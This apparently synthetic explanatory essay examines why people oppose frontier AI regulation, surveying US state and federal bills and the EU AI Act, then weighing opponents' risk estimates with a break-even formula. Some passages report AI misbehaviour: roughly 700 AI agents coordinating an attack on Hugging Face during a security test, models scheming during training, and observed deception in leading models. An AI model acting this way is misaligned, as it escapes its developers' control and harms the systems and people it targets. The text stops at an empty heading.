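# Why people oppose rules for frontier AI: low risk estimates or other reasons

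## Which rules for frontier AI are in dispute, and who has opposed them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, as opposed to systems that do one job, such as classifying images or processing insurance claims. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counts only five to ten American firms that do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

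Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed legal duties for frontier AI firms, mostly because they fear a catastrophe. American bills tend to define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least about fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, while some campaigners for the bills are worried about human extinction. The harm could come through misuse, where people use an AI system to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where the system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop.

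Many people oppose these duties, some because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely and others for reasons that have little to do with the odds. It is unclear how many would drop their objections if a catastrophe seemed more likely.

### From promises to prohibition

The rules in dispute run from very light to very heavy.

| Kind of rule | What it makes a developer do |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a promise, for example to let a government test a model before release, with no legal penalty for breaking it |
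| Disclosure rule | Publish safety plans and test results, or report serious incidents, without needing anyone's permission |
| Outside audit | Open its records and models to an independent body, which checks whether it does what the law or its own safety plan demands |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens |
| Licensing | Get a government's permission before it trains or releases a model |
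| Halt | Stop building more capable systems, for a fixed time or until some condition holds |

The order is rough, because open-ended damages can worry a company more than a licence that an agency grants on request, and most bills mix several kinds of rule. Licensing is hotly debated, but no state or federal statute has created a licensing body for frontier AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one in 2023. The federal government did impose restrictions on models in June 2026.

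### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, shaped the American debate. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million worth of computing. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training began and build in a way to shut the model down. The final text of *SB 1047* also required a yearly outside audit from January 2026. It barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could sue for damages if a developer neglected its duties and such a harm followed.

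The bill combined disclosure, audit and liability rules, but did not require licensing. The developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and no official would have had to approve a model before it went on sale. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter disclosure bill by the same senator. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million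 per violation.

New York and Illinois followed the same pattern with some changes, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares in detail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315, which the legislature passed in the spring of 2026 and the governor has since signed, sets the same reporting deadline and maximum fine. It is the strictest of the three laws because it requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

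Two further California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling AI audits under state law unless they register and meet tests of independence, while SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential. Developers still have an incentive to get an audit, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model may take it into account, though the audit does not settle the case. Nine days after the signing, Newsom ordered his officials to speed up both laws and to study stronger measures, such as placing auditors inside the companies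 and a "kill switch" that the state could verify.

### Washington and the states

Congress has passed no frontier AI law. For much of 2025 and 2026, the federal debate was instead about preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a clause that would have frozen state AI laws for ten years. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. A White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Neither the order nor the framework had the force of a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

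White House opposition could stop even a fairly light state bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican disclosure bill that called for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

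In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have written most of the state duties into federal law and, in return, barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze on state regulation. These critics wanted stronger rules, so counting everyone who "opposed federal AI regulation" that summer would group them with people who wanted none.

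On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and report critical incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
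- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending must keep a licensed outside body on hand to judge, continuously, whether they hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Provisional orders would lapse after 45 days and final ones after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Unlike licensing, which keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, the bill would allow a release unless an official found a reason to stop it, and the government would carry the burden of proof.

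The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan has begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Trump remains president. The same survey covers one of the strictest proposals, a bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Wiener,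 the state senator behind SB 1047, has won a seat in the House.

The European Union acted earlier, with one statute for all member states, the AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must also notify the European Commission, test and secure the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, have a model taken off the market, but providers do not need a licence to release one.

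### Who opposed SB 1047, and the four reasons

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly resisted the AI bill that California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The industry called the bill an "innovation killer", and Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports an intense lobbying campaign.

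The most consequential opponent was the governor, who did not dismiss the danger. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public might gain a false sense of security. He also mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is hard to know how much each point mattered to him. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so how heavy the earlier bill's duties were probably mattered to him at least as much as how it selected models.

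Newsom's case also shows that asking whether someone is for or against regulation is too crude, because a person can oppose licensing, or a bill well short of it, and still want developers to publish their safety plans. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it supported SB 813 and AB 1405 and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the same two bills over which government should make the rules, arguing that a separate Californian regime would add to a patchwork of standards.

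The reasons people give fall into four groups, and one person may hold several at once.

The most familiar reason for opposing rules for frontier AI is a low risk estimate. A person's risk estimate is the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)" when the catastrophe is extinction or something like it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, says that his own estimate is on the low side and that he would rather apply existing laws, industry by industry. He doubts that a ban on AI systems that improve themselves would work, because nobody has defined what would be banned. But he would require companies to secure their training systems and report serious incidents, and he likes the idea of independent testers with real access.

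Others object on principle that writing, publishing and running software are liberties the state needs an exceptional reason to restrict. Montana put a version of this principle into law in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act allows the state to restrict lawful private computing only where the restriction is necessary and "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety.

Some opponents of AI rules may have commercial motives, though these are hard to measure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, campaigns for a single national rulebook in place of state laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding the state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra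 tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The association does not oppose all oversight. At a debate in December 2026, its president, Matt Schruers, agreed with a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate that AI needs more of it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The remaining reason is doubt that regulators can do the job. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier systems may soon deceive their developers or help people make biological weapons. But they also think the government has too little technical expertise, and they expect rules that single out models by computing power to become outdated. They give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but could beat many of the largest models at coding and mathematics. A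 regulator could update the threshold, but would need to know a great deal to do it well, and companies would have a motive to stay just under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, covering any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount.

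## How can you tell whether an objection depends on a low risk estimate?

You can tell whether an objection depends on a low risk estimate by imagining that the person's estimate is higher and their other beliefs are the same, then checking whether the objection still follows. Ball and Ramakrishnan already expect frontier AI to become dangerous, so a higher estimate would do little to answer their doubts about the government's competence. Lorica puts the risk on the low side and might change his mind if he came to think it was high.

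One can test an objection by raising the risk estimate while holding fixed the person's views on what a rule would cost, how well it would work and what harm it might do. Those views determine how far the estimate has to rise before the objection fails, so the test often gives a threshold instead of a yes or no. For example, someone might have good reason to oppose licensing if they put the risk at 2 percent but not if they put it at 20 percent.

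### Reasons and motives

The test applies to the reason that would justify a position, which may differ from someone's motive for holding it. Suppose a lobbyist for an AI company argues that a licensing agency could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Her salary may explain why she makes the argument, but a professor with no money at stake could make the same argument, and it would be just as right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a similar distinction between objective reasons for acting and the subjective reasons that explain what people do.

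People who want more government action have motives too. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, argue that American officials overspent on domestic security after the 11 September 2001 attacks, partly because they feared being blamed for another attack. In their view, political pressure explains the spending but does not justify it.

Redoing an argument with a higher risk estimate tests whether it still holds, but doesn't show what the person would do. A lobbyist whose argument fails at a risk of 20 percent may find another one. Some people may also have disliked regulation first and settled on a low risk estimate afterwards. How people behaved when the danger seemed to grow is better evidence of their motives than their arguments are.

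### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the risk estimate above which a rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost. Calculating it is a version of the "breakeven analysis" that Sunstein (2014), a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends in *The Limits of Quantification*. In this analysis, a government agency that cannot measure a rule's benefits asks how large they would have to be to justify the cost.

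Sunstein's example is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The US Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, but the benefits it could price came to only $265 million to $396 million. The break-even question is whether the benefits it could not price, such as sparing a parent the lifelong anguish of having backed a car over their own child, were worth at least the difference. If an agency cannot set upper or lower bounds on the value of such benefits, Sunstein recommends that it state the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile.

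With AI, the missing number is often the probability. Mueller and Stewart faced the same problem with terrorism. They calculated the benefit of security spending by multiplying the probability of a successful attack, the loss it would cause and the share of the risk that the spending removed. Then they set the benefit equal to the cost and solved for the probability. The extra spending was $75 billion a year, and they generously assumed it removed 45 percent of the risk. To pay for itself, it would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year that would each have done $100 million of damage, or one nuclear explosion in New York every thirty years that would have done $5 trillion of damage.

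Their objection to the spending therefore depends on a low risk estimate. By their figures, the spending would have a net cost of $53 billion a year if the yearly chance of the nuclear attack were 1 percent, and a net benefit of $150 billion a year if it were 10 percent.

A rule for frontier AI needs one more term, because it might itself make a catastrophe more likely, for example by holding back careful companies while careless ones take the lead. The terms are:

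- p, the risk estimate, is the probability of a catastrophe without the rule.
- f, the effectiveness, is the share of that probability that the rule would remove.
- a, the added risk, is the probability of catastrophe that the rule itself would create.
- L is the loss from a catastrophe, in money.
- C is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that people would get late or not at all.

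All of them have to cover the same period, such as ten years. With the rule in force, the probability of a catastrophe is p × (1 − f) + a. The rule has therefore lowered the probability by p × f − a, and it pays if

(p × f − a) × L > C

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (C/L + a) / f

The numbers in the next table are invented. They are based on a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, equivalent to a little more than a million deaths at $9 million per "statistical life", which Sunstein gives as the standard American figure in 2014.

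| Rule | Cost | Effectiveness | Added risk | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | $50 billion | 10% | none | 5% |
| Licensing by a weak agency | $50 billion | 1% | none | 50% |
| Licensing that also creates danger | $50 billion | 10% | 0.5 percentage points | 10% |
| Disclosure rule | $1 billion | 2% | none | 0.5% |

The licence in the top row costs $50 billion, which is 0.5 percent of $10 trillion. Dividing that by its effectiveness of 10 percent gives a break-even probability of 5 percent. The disclosure rule removes much less of the danger, but it costs so little that it breaks even at 0.5 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent could therefore consistently support disclosure and oppose licensing.

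A difference between two people's risk estimates should lead them to disagree about a rule only if the break-even probability lies between the estimates. Suppose two people accept the cost and effectiveness in the top row, but one puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 90 percent. Both estimates are above the break-even probability, so both should want the licence. If they still disagree about licensing, the cause is another term in the formula or something outside it.

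Passing the break-even point also means only that a rule is better than no rule. At a risk estimate of 5.5 percent, the licence in the top row would bring a net benefit of $5 billion and the disclosure rule $10 billion, so someone who could have only one should choose disclosure. The licence becomes the better choice above about 6.1 percent. Mueller and Stewart similarly argue that anyone who finds the nuclear scenario likely should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism in particular, instead of tens of billions a year on general protection.

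### How the objections enter the formula

People who give a low estimate of p usually also give a high estimate of C. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who calls the case against regulating AI for existential risks "overwhelming" because regulation would get in the way of extraordinary benefits. A higher p weakens this objection, but how much depends on the size of those benefits. If licensing delayed them at a cost of $500 billion, the break-even probability in the top row would rise from 5 percent to 50 percent. At $1 trillion it would reach 100 percent, and above that even a certain catastrophe would not justify licensing, because the licence would prevent only a tenth of the loss.

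Doubts about regulators concern f. Newsom raised one when he complained that SB 1047 might miss small, specialised models, and so did Ball and Ramakrishnan with their example of o1-mini. A higher risk estimate weakens these doubts too, since even the weak agency in the table is worth having if the risk is above 50 percent. But if the agency removed less than 0.5 percent of the danger, no risk estimate would be high enough to justify it.

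Some people think f could be far higher than in the table. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. In it, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps that risk, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. This 47 percent effectiveness would lower the break-even probability of a $50 billion rule to about 1 percent. The figures are the project's own judgments, and Gan uses them as an illustration, so they are weak evidence about what a real regulator could do.

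Gan's calculation also shows that f may change with p. If the starting probability is 25 percent and the same regime cuts the accumulated danger in the same proportion, the probability falls to 10 percent, so the effectiveness is 60 percent, higher than in the more dangerous scenario. When the danger is extreme, a catastrophe that a rule prevents in one month may well happen in a later one. Raising p while holding f fixed can therefore make a rule look somewhat better than it would be.

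The fear that a rule would backfire concerns a, the added risk, and whether a high risk estimate can outweigh it depends on whether a grows with p. If a is a fixed 0.5 percentage points, a high enough p outweighs it, as in the table. But if a is a share k of p, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × (f − k). When k is at least as large as f, this is zero or negative whatever p is, so no risk estimate can justify the rule. A licence that removed 10 percent of the danger and put back 5 percent would break even at a risk estimate of 10 percent, but if it put back 10 percent, it would never break even.

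In Gan's model, the added risk could grow with the danger under some assumptions. Some of the danger comes from training stronger systems with unknown properties, and some builds up each month that dangerous systems are in use. Slower development gives safety researchers more time, which outweighs the extra months of exposure in Gan's main scenario. But if all the danger came from systems in use, and stronger systems were no more dangerous than weaker ones, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and each extra month would do more harm the more dangerous the systems were. A person who believes this has a reason to oppose rules that slow development, and that reason gets stronger as their risk estimate rises.

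Commercial interest is mostly a matter of who bears C. A company may pay a large part of a rule's cost, while the loss from a catastrophe falls on everyone. If the licence in the top row cost one company $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion, the company's break-even probability would be 100 percent, compared with 5 percent for the public. A purely self-interested company could therefore still oppose a rule even if its risk estimate was very high. Gan describes a related problem, in which each AI company gains from developing faster but bears only part of the added danger.

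The company's public argument still needs its own test. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's estimate of the savings from overriding state laws is a claim about the size of C, and it could be right or wrong regardless of what the association's members stand to gain.

### Objections of principle

Some objections don't fit the formula. For example, a person may believe that the state has no right to demand a licence for writing software, whatever the licence costs. They think there are things a government may not do, even if doing them would produce better results. Philosophers call moral theories with such constraints deontological.

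On the strictest version, the constraint holds whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and someone who opposes software licences on that principle would still oppose them however high p was.

Threshold deontology keeps a moral constraint until the consequences of respecting it become terrible enough, after which the consequences determine what is right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but might be allowed to do it to save a thousand. An objection of this kind depends on the risk estimate, though it can stay the same while the estimate rises from 0.1 percent to 5 percent and then fail at 10 percent.

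Some versions use the same threshold for every constraint, and others use a higher one for worse wrongs. If the threshold varies, a much smaller danger could justify making a company publish its safety plan than could justify banning its research. The same reasoning applies to permissions. If developers have a right to build what they like even when the world would be better off without it, that right may also no longer hold when the results become awful enough.

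A well-known problem for threshold deontology is explaining why the threshold should be a thousand lives instead of nine hundred. Critics also suspect that a sliding threshold is really a way of adding up consequences with some of them weighted more heavily. AI raises a further difficulty, because the standard examples involve certain deaths, while rules for frontier AI guard against something that may never happen. A threshold deontologist has to decide whether a 1 percent chance of a million deaths counts the same as ten thousand certain deaths. If the possible deaths count for nothing until the catastrophe is nearly certain, the objection will hold at almost any risk estimate that people actually have.

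Some people who appeal to liberty treat its loss as a cost rather than a constraint. That cost belongs in C, and a large enough danger can outweigh it. Sunstein accepts that goods such as dignity differ in kind from money, but he thinks a regulator has to give them some value in the end. One way to find out which view an objector holds is to ask whether any level of danger would change their mind.

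### What the formula cannot settle

Extinction has no agreed dollar value. American agencies value a statistical life at $9 million, based on evidence that people will pay about $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but that figure probably doesn't measure the value of all humanity. Multiplying it by eight billion people anyway gives a loss of $72,000 trillion, and the licence in the top row then breaks even at a risk estimate of about 1 in 144,000. At that scale the cost of the rule hardly matters, but the added risk matters a great deal. With an added risk of 0.5 percentage points, the licence would still need a risk estimate of 5 percent to break even, because a larger L doesn't reduce a divided by f. People who worry about extinction should therefore argue less about what a rule costs and more about whether it would work or backfire.

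A regulator can avoid putting a price on extinction by choosing a level of safety and looking for the cheapest way to reach it. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Sunstein recommends this where the damage could be catastrophic. The method helps in choosing between rules, but it does not justify the chosen level of safety to an opponent who questions it.

People also disagree about p by far more than the gaps between the rows of the table, and some opponents think any estimate of it is too unreliable to use. Break-even analysis requires only a judgment about whether the risk is above or below some figure, not a precise estimate. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that even this is easy when knowledge is poor. He points out that agencies have been bad at judging how plausible unlikely disasters are, and failed to foresee that terrorists might fly planes into buildings or that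 a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Officials may also notice mainly the evidence that fits their existing views on regulation, for or against.

Farber adds that it is a mistake to compare the most likely level of harm with the break-even point when there is a small chance of something much worse. Someone might be 90 percent sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe is close to zero but see a 10 percent chance that it is 80 percent. Their average estimate is about 8 percent, which is enough to justify the licence in the top row, though they would probably say a catastrophe is very unlikely.

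Finally, people often have several reasons that interact. An opponent of the $50 billion licence might put the risk at 8 percent and think the agency would remove 5 percent of it. At that level of effectiveness, the licence breaks even at a risk of 10 percent, so the opponent is right to reject it. Raising the risk estimate to 12 percent would change the answer, and so would convincing the opponent that the agency could remove 10 percent of the danger. The objection therefore depends equally on the low risk estimate and the doubt about regulators. Someone who also had an absolute objection to licensing software would still oppose the licence after changing their mind about both.

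## What do opponents who think catastrophe unlikely argue?

Opponents who think an AI catastrophe unlikely hold three positions that people often confuse. Some give catastrophe a low probability. Some refuse to give a probability because they think nobody can estimate one well enough to justify a law. Others doubt that developers will lose control of their systems but expect criminals and hostile states to misuse them. Some opponents combine these views. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who have made one of the most detailed cases against restricting frontier AI, refuse to give a probability and also worry about misuse.

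### Putting a low number on it

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01 percent, lower than the chance that an asteroid does. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world and cannot really plan, and that intelligence does not come with a desire to dominate. In 2024 he said that researchers should have at least the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they rush to control systems smarter than people. He opposed SB 1047 and wants governments to regulate products instead of research.

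Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, once compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection to SB 1047 depended less on the odds of catastrophe. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the blender and the bomb and leave the motor's maker alone. The comparison works for misuse, but it assumes that a model does no harm until somebody puts it to use. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) recounts how, during a security test in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, at a point when there was no product to regulate.

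Machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They argue that developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over a person, because they can inspect and change every number in its network and test it as often as they like. They expect superhuman systems to remain controllable too. In a passage that Gyges quotes in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), they argue that each generation of controllable systems can help control the next.

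In a second essay they attacked the "counting argument" for scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal while a well-behaved system needs a benign one, so there are many more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Gyges compares this to the creationist claim that evolution could never have produced a working protein because far more possible proteins fail than work. Both arguments assume a random draw, but neither evolution nor training draws at random.

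This is a good rebuttal, but it only removes a reason to expect scheming and doesn't show that scheming is rare. The 1 percent estimate must therefore depend mostly on the argument about control, which is weaker if developers cannot understand the numbers they can inspect.

Belrose also has other reasons to oppose a worldwide pause. She thinks governments would probably never achieve a pause that did what its advocates want, and that the powers needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She could hold either objection even if she put the chance of catastrophe well above 1 percent.

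Gyges also opposes a long ban, and thinks the campaign for one gets in the way of better measures, including safety evaluations and criteria for releasing models. Gyges would worry more if any of the main technical arguments proved very wrong for the newest systems. Gyges is least confident in the argument that frontier AI needs too much computing power and electricity for a system in somebody's basement to improve itself explosively. Much more efficient algorithms or computers would undermine that argument.

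### What a delay would cost

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, is unusually open about how far his position depends on numbers. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed views that made him more optimistic about AI and therefore less likely to support heavy regulation. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die of disease and old age in the meantime.

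The break-even point lies between his two examples. Eight billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At his figure of a billion deaths a decade, a year's delay would lose 100 million lives, so it would have to cut the risk by at least 1.25 points to break even. His figure is too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Using that number lowers the break-even point to 0.75 points, and it falls further if AI could save only some of those people.

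Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, as Belrose and Pope do, could therefore justify a year's delay only if it removed at least three quarters of the danger. A licence that delayed AI by a month would have to remove only about 6 percent of it. A low estimate is thus a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a short delay for testing.

Barnett's second premise is that delay would not make AI much safer. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. In a comment under Barnett's essay, the blogger titotal objected that people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast. Learning from accidents also works only if people survive the first serious one.

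Barnett adds that current models seem well-behaved, and that there is little reason to think they are pretending, beyond the fact that it is logically possible. The second claim is too strong. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats deception as an engineering problem, acknowledges that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models.

The sums above count only people now alive, so Barnett also has to reject an argument about future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that extinction would also prevent more than 10²³ future lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk outweighs billions of lives saved by faster progress. Barnett replies that an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. He considers the replacement of humanity a disaster for eight billion people, but argues that the cosmos would not stay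 empty. Many people would not find that consoling, and readers who care whether their descendants exist will put the break-even point far lower than he does.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only people now alive count. He assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and that they could live for about 1,400 if AI kept their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence then raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 percent. Bostrom doesn't endorse the narrow moral view behind the calculation or draw a policy from it, and in his more detailed models a short pause just before deployment is often best. But his result shows that someone who expects benefits this large could favour going ahead even if they thought the risk was high.

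### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone's estimate should count for much, including a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from what a government owes its citizens. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict the release of open models must therefore be able to explain their probability to the people who lose by it. Forecasters have three ways to justify a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that all of them fail for extinction from AI:

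- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened, and the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution says little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.
- **Theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.
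- **Judgment.** Forecasters can simply say what they think, but their answers differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a record of accurate forecasting. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters said practically zero.

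They also argue that a good track record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster estimates small risks accurately. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, would need about a hundred million forecasts to reliably rank the first above the second, so they conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

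The number is so large partly because they assume the two people forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, or about a thousand if all of them concerned events with a probability below 1 percent. So the exaggeration is detectable in principle. But their earlier point still holds, because skill at forecasting unlikely everyday events may not carry over to superintelligence.

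Opponents also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also encourages unsure forecasters to guess high, because it infinitely penalises anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they had believed this forecast, they would have supported making the safe transition to such systems a global priority. They discounted it because the question defined "intelligence"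 as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would give more weight to forecasts of real economic effects.

#### Does uncertainty favour the opponents?

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful for policy. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has a professional stake in the question. Aryeh Englander made a simpler objection in a reply on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil. He asked how they can know that restrictions are likely to make these risks worse if nobody can estimate them. He agreed that policies should be useful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be useful if it is high.

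Deep uncertainty about the risk does not support a low estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this figure would describe current AI, not the future systems that worry people. The tournament figures lead to a similar conclusion. An official who did not know which to trust, and so gave equal weight to each group's median and upper and lower quartiles, would average the six numbers to about 2.8 percent, mostly because of the highest one.

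Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that averaging six guesses doesn't turn them into evidence. That may be right, but officials still have to act, and leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision made without a reliable probability. Narayanan and Kapoor settle the matter by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk because nobody is using a low estimate to justify restrictions. This is a principle about government, and a person can accept it while thinking the risk is high. Anyone who rejects it needs at least a rough estimate of the risk.

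Another reader, commenting on the 2024 essay, raised a problem that affects both sides. Anyone estimating the danger "without the rule" has to assume something about what companies would do anyway, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that work. Economists studying climate change can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but it is much harder to describe AI development in which nobody tries to make AI do what it is told.

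### Slow diffusion

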